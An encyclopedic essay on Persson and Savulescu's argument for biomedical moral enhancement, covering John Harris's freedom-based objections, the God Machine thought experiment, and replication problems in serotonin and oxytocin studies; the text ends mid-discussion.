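# Persson and Savulescu's Case for Biomedical Moral Enhancement, and the Turn to AI

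## Why did Persson and Savulescu think that humanity needs moral enhancement?

Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of people's moral motives, judgement or conduct. Parents, teachers and priests have always attempted it. Since 2008 philosophers have argued over whether it should also be attempted medically, with drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods, an approach called moral bioenhancement. Its best-known advocates are Ingmar Persson, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, who was at Oxford when the two wrote their main works on it. They hold that human beings now have technology that could end worthwhile life on Earth, that human moral psychology is unfit to handle it, and that education alone will probably not correct this in time. John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, has opposed them for most of the debate. From 2015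 Savulescu and others also proposed another route to moral improvement, artificial intelligence that advises people or questions their moral reasoning.

Persson and Savulescu first set out their case in a 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and expanded it into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They most fear what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible.

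### What counts as moral enhancement

People disagree about what it is to become morally better. In *Moral Enhancement*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008) avoided some of this disagreement by considering only motives. He defined a person as morally enhancing herself if she alters herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to leave her with better future motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. Because the definition compares whole sets of motives, one motive may get worse if the others improve enough. An alteration counts if it could reasonably be expected beforehand to improve her motives, even if it turns out not to. The method can be anything from quiet reflection to a pill. A person enhanced in this sense will not necessarily behave better or have a finer character.

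Douglas wanted a counterexample to the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. Critics often complain that a cleverer or longer-lived person gains at everyone else's expense, but that complaint has little force against someone whose motives towards others have improved. Douglas thought the clearest candidates were reductions in "counter-moral emotions" such as a strong aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence. More sympathy is a less certain gain, since someone already overwhelmed by sympathy would not be better for having more.

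In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) define moral enhancement more narrowly. An intervention must strengthen a person's disposition to try, for its own sake, to do what she thinks she ought to do. Swimming lessons don't qualify, because they improve a person's ability to rescue the drowning but not her motivation. Threats of punishment don't qualify either, because people who obey out of fear are no better morally. The attitudes to strengthen are altruism, meaning concern that others fare well for their own sake, and a sense of justice. In a looser sense, they also count changes that remove obstacles, such as less greed or more courage.

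Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of general mental powers such as memory, attention or reasoning, by any means. Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument depends on distinguishing it from moral enhancement, because the danger they describe comes from people who become more capable without becoming morally better. Not everyone accepts this distinction. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that nobody can aim at another person's cognitive flourishing without also aiming at certain moral goods, and Harris thinks that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement.

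### From small groups to global technology

In an essay drawn from the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue that for most of humanity's roughly 150,000 years, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that could change only a few acres of land. Life in such groups favoured care for relatives and familiar associates, mistrust of strangers, and close attention to the near future. People came to feel guilty about harm they had caused alone, but much less so about harm they had merely allowed or had caused along with many others. These habits protected a village reasonably well, but they are a poor guide for somebody whose car exhaust, added to that of a billion others, will do its damage on another continent at the end of the century.

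Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan argue that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, like the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator's chemicals. On this view, people's concern widens without any drug once they are safe and prosperous. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, accept much of this but think it covers only part of the problem. Nepotism persists among the safe and wealthy. People also care less about their own distant future than about next week, which hostility to outsiders doesn't explain. Nor does sympathy grow with the number of sufferers, since one visible victim can move people as much as a crowd. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* raises the more basic objection that a disposition's origin doesn't matter, only whether it is undesirable and whether anyone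 can change it. That seems right. The evolutionary account is at most evidence that these dispositions are hard to change, and the case for reform could rest on present behaviour alone.

Persson and Savulescu condensed the rest of the 2008 argument into five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes in full. In paraphrase:

1. Doing great harm is fairly easy, and much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
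2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would quicken, brings the means of harming millions within reach of small groups and even individuals.
3. However tiny the share of people who want to use such means, a population as large as the Earth's will contain some, unless moral enhancement reaches very widely.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
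5. So scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

None of the five requires the moral enhancement to be biomedical. Persson and Savulescu turn to biomedicine because they doubt that moral teaching is enough. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they note that humanity has had moral teachers since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, but think it has improved much less morally than technically since then. They suspect that teaching mostly gives people knowledge of what is good, while people lack a motive strong enough to overcome selfishness and xenophobia. They argue that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biomedical means could in principle influence them, though in 2008 they thought such treatment was possible in practice only to a very small extent.

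The historical judgement is open to challenge. Harris points out that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism within a hundred years. Persson and Savulescu themselves cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if the death rate had been that of a typical tribal society. They reply that the power of weapons has grown faster than people's restraint, so one outbreak of violence could now end everything.

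### The lone attacker and the indifferent majority

Persson and Savulescu describe two different dangers in these writings. One is the rare person who wants to kill on a vast scale and has the means. A nuclear bomb is still hard to build, but they think one person could make a biological weapon. They cite Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and whose published results might help someone do the same with smallpox. They also quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century.

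Harris objects that wickedness is only one source of such disasters. Rees worried as much about incompetent people, the "global village idiots", and nobody intended the Chernobyl disaster. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that they never claimed moral enhancement was sufficient to remove the danger, only that it was necessary.

The other danger comes from ordinary, decent people. Savulescu and Persson explain it with the tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each gains by grazing more cattle. Restraint makes sense for any one herdsman only if he trusts enough of the others to hold back too. Without that trust, they strip the pasture and starve. Climate change has the same structure, but it involves billions of people, most of them strangers to one another. Each does too little damage to notice, and the worst losses fall on poor countries and on people not yet born. Global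 poverty persists for similar reasons. Rich democracies profess the equal worth of all people, yet Persson and Savulescu note that only a few had met the United Nations' decades-old target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

Savulescu and Persson think democracy is unlikely to correct for this on climate policy, because a shared bias towards the near and the familiar makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which concerns voters who judge independently and are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right in about 98% of votes. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

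The dangers therefore need different remedies. Among voters, a small average moral improvement could turn a losing policy into a winning one, even if many people stayed the same. Raising the average would do almost nothing to stop lone attackers, because the treatment has to reach the few people who might carry out an attack. The dangers are still connected, since wars are more likely in a warmer world with less water and farmland, and some of the parties will have nuclear weapons.

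### Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

Harris spent the most effort on the first of the five claims. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu had illustrated it with the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes. They said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". On Flight 253 to Detroit in December 2009, a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people aboard. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save as many. Vaccines save even more lives. Giving 32 children a dose of polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes little longer than the shooting did, and the eradication of smallpox still saves lives every year.

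Persson and Savulescu reply that they were talking about opportunities. Anyone who drives through a town could plough into a crowd on any day. Hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many people, because a rescuer has to be in the right place when many lives are threatened. They think smallpox supports their side. The World Health Organization's campaign against it ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country, whereas colonists once spread the disease with infected blankets and no medical knowledge. Charity is an awkward case for them, since by their own figure most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime through donations. They answer that this depends on two unusual circumstances, vast inequality and aid agencies that other people have built.

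They have a further argument that doesn't depend on killing being easier than saving. A life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, so a killer is responsible for the loss of all the good years ahead. A rescuer secures only one of those conditions and cannot take credit for all those years. But Persson and Savulescu define benefiting somebody as making them better off than they would have been without the act, which weakens this argument. If a swimmer would have drowned and instead lives forty good years, then by that definition the rescue gave her those forty years, exactly as many as a murder would have taken from her.

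The asymmetry is harder to deny in extreme cases. Harris says that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him first. But the rescuer saves it only until the next madman or asteroid, while a destroyer needs to succeed only once. Harris nearly grants this when he remarks that there is no such thing as "*ensuring* safety". The asymmetry does not settle whether organised defence can keep pace with attack. Vaccination programmes are some evidence that it can, but counting the opportunities of individual motorists is not evidence either way.

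### Why the 2008 article called for compulsion

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the threat of a lone attacker leads to an argument for compulsory treatment. Suppose that N people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that each has an independent chance p of succeeding in any year. The chance that all of them fail in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Let p be 1 in 10,000 and N be 8,000, about one person in a million. Suppose also that a moral treatment works on 99% of those who take it.

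| Who takes the treatment | Would-be attackers left | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8,000 | 55% | Near certainty |
| A tenth of the attackers | 7,208 | 51% | Near certainty |
| All of the attackers | 80 | 0.8% | 55% |

In a 2008 passage quoted in Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), Persson and Savulescu argued that moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because those who need it are least inclined to use it. A voluntary scheme would therefore barely reduce the risk, however good the drug. They concluded that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory".

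The bottom row of the table is also a problem for Persson and Savulescu's argument. If everyone were treated, the yearly risk would look tolerable, but the risk over a century would still be 55%. To keep the risk over a century to about 1%, the treatment would have to leave only one attacker in the world. Harris made much the same point without the numbers, arguing that if a few malevolent people are enough to make the risk unacceptable, a universal treatment that only reduces malevolence would not remove that risk.

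Others objected to the compulsion itself. Harris objected on grounds of freedom, and the philosopher Rakić, whom Gibson discusses, objected because forced enhancement might itself be a form of Ultimate Harm. Gibson looks for a way to avoid compulsion. If bad conduct spreads from person to person as infections do, enough volunteers could produce something like herd immunity, and immoral behaviour would decline even among people who refused the treatment. In the table's terms, N would fall by more than the number of volunteers. This is plausible for terrorists radicalised through a movement, but less so for someone with a grievance who works alone in a laboratory.

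By 2017 Persson and Savulescu had moved to a proposal they called "cautious". They accepted that biomedical means might be open to misuse, would not suffice without education and legal reform, and might never prove safe and effective, but argued that the need is so great that research should go ahead. They still did not rule out imposing enhancement without consent, particularly on children, whom ordinary upbringing already coerces. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accuses them of back-pedalling, without noticing, from guaranteeing that catastrophe will not happen to improving people's motivation. The charge is largely fair. Better motives in most people would leave the table almost unchanged, so the cautious proposal offers little protection against the lone attacker. It is much better suited to the problem of the indifferent majority, where a modest and incomplete improvement could still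 change what governments do.

### Does the cure need faster science?

In *The perils of failing to enhance* (March 2010), Elizabeth Fenton identified a problem with Persson and Savulescu's argument. Altering altruism with drugs or genetic changes would require much more scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement might deliver. If scientific progress is both the threat and the only source of the remedy, slowing it keeps the remedy out of reach. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, raise the same worry that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement.

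Fenton also thought that Persson and Savulescu undervalued the benefits of science in their 2008 article. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replied that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for those who face disease or crop failure. Forgoing progress is also risky, Fenton argued, if dealing with climate change requires cleverer scientists. Harris added that waiting does harm too, because people die every day of causes that faster research might have removed.

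Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed halting scientific progress. They had called it worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they want moral bioenhancement urgently, so they have no reason to hold back research that might produce it. "Why can't we have both?" they ask, with some of the accelerated science going towards moral bioenhancement. Their position is therefore consistent, but the critics' reading was somewhat understandable, since the 2008 article said it would be bad for humanity if knowledge kept growing, even by traditional means. In a later paper they went further and speculated that technological development has been for the worse overall since it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and will remain so as long as people cannot handle such power responsibly.

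Pursuing both still leaves a problem of timing, because new biology may help someone make a weapon years before it yields a treatment for malevolence. Until then, people would have stronger technology and the same motives. Persson and Savulescu concede that moral bioenhancement will take time to develop, "quite possibly too much time". They would start anyway, because they see almost no chance of removing the destructive power that people already have.

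## Would moral enhancement take away the freedom to do wrong?

Even if moral bioenhancement arrived in time and worked, Harris would object that it threatened the freedom to choose wrongly. He thinks people should not give up this freedom, because there is no virtue without it. He takes the objection from *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's poem about the fall of Adam and Eve, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that God could have made the fall impossible, but that not even God could have done that and left people free.

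Harris starts from the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. One cause of this gap is weakness of will, the failure to do what one is convinced one ought to do, and Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at acting on what they know. But he thinks freedom depends on the gap too. If knowledge of the good led automatically to good conduct, nobody would be choosing the good, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He fears measures that make wrongdoing impossible, but he doesn't object to upbringing, education or law, which give people reasons to behave well and leave them able to behave badly.

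Persson and Savulescu had given Harris some cause to worry about freedom. They ended their 2008 article with the Deplorable Word, a curse in C.S. Lewis's children's stories that kills everyone in the world except the speaker. In a passage that Harris quotes, they suggested that the only solution might be to engineer people so that they can never say it, or never want to. Harris found this chilling. He writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he might lack the courage when the time came, and that freedom is perhaps more precious than life.

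It is hard to fault Harris for being willing to take that risk himself. But this is a weak answer to the threat of Ultimate Harm, because many of the people who died would have chosen otherwise, and nobody would be left to enjoy the freedom. The objection is more serious if it concerns what enhancement would do to people who would survive with or without it.

### Doing wrong and choosing wrong

In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) finds an ambiguity in Harris, who sometimes defends the freedom to do immoral things and sometimes the freedom to choose them. Pugh illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a violent young man, Alex, undergoes an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form a violent intention, he feels so sick that he can't carry it out. He has lost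 some freedom of action, but he can still choose violence. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that would restrict Alex's freedom of choice by changing his emotions so that he never decides to attack anyone.

Burgess's version would not count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, since Alex's motives may be as bad as ever, but the revised version might. Pugh thinks Harris has a reason not to separate freedom of choice from freedom of action, since Harris sees little value in a decision that cannot affect the world. The distinction still matters. A drug that strengthens sympathy does not affect a person's freedom of action, so if it threatens any freedom, it must be freedom of choice.

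### The reply from determinism

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement cannot reduce freedom, whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything that happens, including every human decision. If people can be free even when causes settle whether they will do what they think good, then a "judicious" use of moral bioenhancement only changes the outcome that those causes produce. People would do what they think good more often, perhaps always, as a morally perfect person would today. If people are free only because causes do not settle whether they will do what they think good, then enhancement cannot be fully effective, because their freedom limits what it can do.

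The first half is weaker than it seems, because philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism do not count every caused action as free. Most of them would say that a man who gives away his savings after reading about a famine acts freely, but that a man who does so under hypnosis does not, although both actions have causes. So whether a drug that causes good behaviour is compatible with freedom depends on how it works, and perhaps on who administers it.

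The second half assumes that a drug would leave the undetermined part of decision-making intact, and nothing guarantees that. A sedative can stop an assault whether or not determinism is true, and a subtler drug might turn an open choice into a settled one. Even if freedom did survive the treatment, Persson and Savulescu would pay for it in effectiveness. Their lone attacker has to be stopped almost without fail, and a treatment that its users can override is poor protection against such a person. (If determinism is true and rules out freedom, a case that neither half covers, people have no freedom for a drug to take away.)

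Their comparison with people who are already good is more persuasive. Harris seems to picture enhanced people as mindless robots. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and would find wrongdoing impossible only in the way a kind person finds it impossible to torture a child. Nobody thinks the kind person less free than someone who is sometimes tempted. They also claim that women are generally more altruistic and less physically aggressive than men, yet no less free, so men who became more like women in these respects would lose no freedom. By 2016 Harris agreed that women are no less free than men. The argument doesn't really depend on the generalisation about the sexes, since altruism varies widely among men and among women.

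A firm disposition to do right therefore does not in itself take away a person's freedom, but how the person acquired it may still matter. Pugh points out that a critic can consistently hold that a naturally altruistic woman is free while a man whom others have altered to be as altruistic as she is is not, because someone else controlled how he came to have his new desires.

### The mechanism that never operates

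Persson and Savulescu also challenge the claim that there is no virtue in doing what one must, using an argument adapted from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they describe a "freaky mechanism" in your brain that would irresistibly make you decide to do the right thing if you were about to decide to do something wrong. In fact you weigh the reasons and decide rightly by yourself, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have decided otherwise, but you reached your decision exactly as a person without the mechanism would have, and it is hard to see why you deserve less praise. If that is correct, the case is a counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise.

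Harris compared the case to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked, and said that you would not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept this but think you would still stay freely, since the lock plays no part in your deliberation. They add a variation in which you don't know whether the door is locked and could check, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. They think it would be peculiar if whether you were staying freely depended on a lock you had freely chosen not to examine. Harris had also argued that anyone who gives up the principle must give up the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu answer that you may have a duty to stay, which you can do, even though you cannot leave.

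Harris goes back to John Locke, the original source of the locked room example. Locke thought that the man in the room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. This seems the best description of the case, since staying can be the man's own act, and to his credit, even though he lacks a liberty he believes he has. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that the mechanism takes away your freedom, and even your ability, to decide to do wrong. Frankfurt's case, which remains controversial, is therefore a good answer to Harris's point about virtue but doesn't address his point about liberty.

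In a 2014 reply that Pugh quotes, Harris shifted his emphasis to liberty, writing that "the issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". This seems at odds with his earlier remark about virtue. Pugh reconciles the two by drawing on Aristotle's view that a flourishing life consists in exercising virtue, not merely in having a good character. On this reading, people are responsible in the way that matters to Harris only if their decisions make a difference to what happens, but with the mechanism in place, the right thing gets done whichever way they were going to decide.

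Pugh doubts that responsibility requires so much. It may be enough that you brought the act about, and not the mechanism. The appeal to flourishing can also count against Harris, because Aristotle thought people need friends and some wealth to flourish, and other people's crimes can take these away.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson extended the mechanism to a whole society in a 2012 article, *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In their story, set in 2050, scientists have modified human neurons so that each one responds to light from outside and sends out a signal when it fires. A worldwide network collects these signals and sends them to the God Machine, a computer that teaches and develops itself. The machine monitors every human being's thoughts, beliefs, desires and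 intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

The machine intervenes only against grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, and ignores small lies, infidelity, petty theft and tax evasion. When somebody has formed the intention to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine changes that person's mind. Savulescu and Persson add that by 2050 it rarely intervenes, because people have also been morally enhanced by biomedical and other means and hardly ever choose to act immorally.

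In 2016 Persson and Savulescu wrote that the freaky mechanism is not a moral enhancement in their sense, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motive to do right. The same is true of the God Machine, which works the same way on a larger scale, and they defend it on other grounds. They say that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse, which is why the machine doesn't prevent petty theft. The law already forbids murder, but people can break the law, whereas the machine would make murder impossible. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they argue that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. They don't expect anyone to build such a machine, but they want to know whether most people's revulsion at the idea has a rational basis.

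In *How to Be Good* (2016), Harris called the machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who at least lets people sin, and complained that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from their smaller wrongs. For the large ones, they cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. Ivan says people claim that man could not have known good and evil without such things, and he asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much".

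Harris answered within weeks, mostly with examples of people who lose an option without finding out. Suppose officials have secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, but you were proud of the passport and felt safer for having it, and that reassurance is now an illusion. Or suppose a seriously ill man has saved up painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable, and the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills. He dies naturally without trying to take them. Harris thinks both people were wronged, and that Persson and Savulescu must deny it.

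The examples show that an option can be worth having even if one never uses it. But Persson and Savulescu already grant that the machine's interference is bad in itself, so the dispute is about how bad. The examples help Harris less here, because people have a good claim to travel, and arguably to decide when to die, but no comparable claim to be able to torture a child. The machine as described also wouldn't swap anyone's pills, since suicide is not among the wrongs it blocks. Ivan's question is still a good one, and Harris's examples don't answer it. The philosopher David DeGrazia, also quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because he thinks moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is.

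Harris has a better argument, which is that any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself and might not keep to the limits that Persson and Savulescu programmed. It might conclude that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, without their ever knowing what they had missed. Both the example and the machine are fanciful, but the 2012 story does describe a computer that develops itself. Persson and Savulescu can stipulate that the machine never goes wrong, but then the thought experiment leaves out one of the most reasonable grounds for disliking the machine.

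### Power that is never used

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks that the debate about determinism and alternatives neglects politics, because freedom also depends on who has power over whom. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody is in a position to interfere with you at will. In Pettit's example, a slave has a benevolent master who could thwart all his plans but never does. The slave is still not free, because he lives as he likes only while his master's kindness lasts. The God Machine has this kind of power over everyone. It acts only against grave wrongs, but its techniques could control people's motives in general. Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, even that of people who never think of committing a crime.

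"Altogether" is too strong unless freedom is all or nothing, because people under the machine could still choose their work, their friends and most of their vices. But Sparrow explains why law-abiding people might reasonably object to a machine that never interferes with them, which Harris's passport example does not. They lose security against future interference, and that matters far more than the option of murder.

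Persson and Savulescu's attempt to make the machine accountable shows how hard this problem is to fix. Harris had asked who would regulate or challenge the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing and torturing the innocent, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. If members were about to decide to change the status of one of these acts, the machine would alter their minds to stop them. Constitutions also put some matters beyond the reach of a majority, but they leave legislators free to think and vote as they choose. An assembly whose decisions the machine could change in this way could hardly be relied on to notice that the machine had gone wrong.

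### A drug that strengthens sympathy

Persson and Savulescu want research into something much more modest. In one of their examples, John, an Oxford mathematics professor who likes expensive claret, looks away every day as he walks past a beggar outside his college who asks for 50 pence towards a night's shelter. He starts taking a drug that makes him more concerned about other people's suffering and better able to imagine it, rather like glasses for moral short-sightedness. Now he notices her distress and gives her an apple, but not money, because he thinks she would spend it unwisely.

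Most of the objections to the God Machine do not apply to John. He can still walk past the beggar, so he keeps his freedom of action and the alternatives that Frankfurt's mechanism removes. Nothing like the cancelled passport has happened to him. No machine is reading his mind or working out new rules for him. He still judges what the beggar needs, and the choice of an apple, wise or not, is his own. If he already believed that he should help but could not bring himself to do it, the drug has reduced his weakness of will, and it would be strange to call that a loss of freedom.

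In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2013) concedes that an intervention which implanted a powerful desire to give to charity might take away some of the recipient's freedom to be immoral, because the desire could be a brute force acting on the true self. He contrasts this with interventions that weaken emotional biases, or the temptation to act against one's sincere moral judgement, which need not have this effect. Persson and Savulescu say they want only the second kind. By more sympathy they mean more sympathy in response to reasons for it, so a drug that made those reasons harder to see would not be enhancing sympathy. This definition answers Harris, but it leaves open whether any real drug works this way.

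Sparrow's objection depends on who gives the drug to whom. Sparrow accepts that people who medicate themselves may become more autonomous, since at worst an earlier self tyrannises over a later one. The objection therefore doesn't apply to John if he chose to take the drug. It would apply if the government had put the drug in his wine, as the compulsory scheme of 2008 might have required. Children are a harder case, and Savulescu and Persson think that enhancement would probably work best on them. They see little difference between shaping a child's sympathies with drugs and shaping them with stories and punishment. Sparrow thinks the difference is large, because a teacher addresses the child as someone who may one day answer back, and must be ready to justify the lesson. Someone who alters a child's brain treats the child as an object, even if the effects on the brain are identical.

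The difference is real, but Pugh doubts that it can support a general ban. He uses philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, under which we should judge an intervention by its benefits and drawbacks, whether or not it works directly on the brain. After studies suggested that a certain shade of pink reduces aggression, a US naval prison painted its holding cells that color. The paint gives inmates no reasons to be less aggressive, and nobody asked for their consent, yet few people think painting the cells was a grave wrong. Prison itself takes away far more freedom of action than the paint does. Opponents of compulsory enhancement therefore face a dilemma. If nothing can outweigh the freedom they defend, then the pink paint looks impermissible too, but if that freedom has only moderate value, preventing serious harm may outweigh it.

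A critic could reply by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. Pugh mentions one possibility, which is that people have more control over influences they can perceive, and an inmate can at least see the colour of the walls. Another possible difference is how much each method can change a person. Paint can do very little, but Sparrow points out that a technology which reliably changed motives could also make a population docile, and that this would probably be easier than making it moral. He would not trust governments with it unless they already had strong democratic institutions and citizens who respected one another's rights, and he wonders whether anyone in such a society would still need moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu might say yes, since voters who guard their own rights well can still neglect foreigners and future generations.

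## Can drugs or genetic methods make people morally better?

John's drug is imaginary, and the hope for a real one rests on the claim that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. To support this claim, Persson and Savulescu trace both dispositions to human evolution and cite studies in which identical twins are closely alike in both. They also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who argues that women on average have more empathy than men, and they consider such a sex difference good evidence of a biological cause.

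Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If scores on an altruism questionnaire correlated at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, the estimate would be 40%. Similarity between identical twins is weaker evidence of genetic influence by itself, because twins usually share a home as well as genes. The sex difference has a similar weakness as evidence, since parents and schools treat boys and girls differently.

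Even a sound estimate of heritability would not identify a target for a drug. Height is highly heritable, but no pill makes a healthy adult taller. Short-sightedness is also heritable, yet glasses correct it without changing any genes. Heritability usually reflects many genes with tiny effects, which makes it hard to find one worth altering. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments* linked variants of a single gene to people's answers to moral dilemmas, but single-gene findings have often failed to replicate. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, a 2015 review, reports that large studies found no consistent link between trust and particular variants of genes related to the hormone oxytocin.

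Persson and Savulescu admit that techniques of moral bioenhancement "are not imminent". In a passage of *Unfit for the Future* that Andersson quotes in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, they add that nobody has yet found a biomedical means with "sufficiently precise effects", and that perhaps nobody ever will. They say this is partly because the field is young. Their better evidence comes from experiments with existing drugs.

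### Serotonin and harming others

In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin by blocking its reabsorption. They compared its effects with those of a placebo and another drug. The volunteers considered dilemmas such as whether to push an innocent person in front of a runaway train to save five others. On citalopram, they were more likely to judge such harm forbidden, but only when it was emotionally vivid. The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. On citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers.

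It is hard to say whether these people had become morally better. Turning down an unfair offer punishes greed at one's own expense, so it may express a sense of justice, but also hurts the other player. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and justice, and here a drug may have strengthened one while weakening the other.

Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer", partly because it made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, reply that if raising serotonin makes people worse, that is a reason to try lowering it. Everybody already has some level of serotonin, and it is unlikely to be the morally best one, because evolution favours reproduction over goodness. This is a good answer to people who oppose all interference, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether to raise or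 lower the level.

Kahane and Savulescu also point out that citalopram changed the moral decisions of people who already had a lot of empathy, but not of people who had little. The second group are presumably the people one would most want to treat.

A later experiment by Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, tested how willing people were to inflict pain on themselves and others. Citalopram increased their aversion to harm, while levodopa, which raises dopamine, made them less altruistic, according to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*. We can learn little from such experiments about long-term treatment. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* warns that single doses of drugs like citalopram can even lower serotonin in some parts of the brain. A great many people take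 these drugs for months or years, and someone would probably have noticed if the drugs made them much more moral.

### Oxytocin, trust and favouritism

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, was for some years a favourite example of a possible moral drug. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested it with the trust game, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Investors who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray sent more than those who had taken a placebo. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* later examined 453 papers, mostly on nasal oxytocin in humans, and the 2005 paper was the most cited among them.

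Later results were much less encouraging. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) failed twice to reproduce a related finding, that people on oxytocin take less care to seal an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. The 2015 review of oxytocin and trust counted six failures to replicate Kosfeld's result.

Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, who included the senior author of the 2005 paper, then registered their hypothesis in advance and ran a much larger test. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, they describe giving 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp either oxytocin or a salt solution. They expected the largest effect among men who had briefly met the other players, but found none. They concluded in 2020 that the general hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". In a report that Espinosa recommended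 for Peer Community In Registered Reports, Charlotte Kroll and colleagues also found no meaningful effect, either in their own 211 participants or after adding data on 321 of Declerck's.

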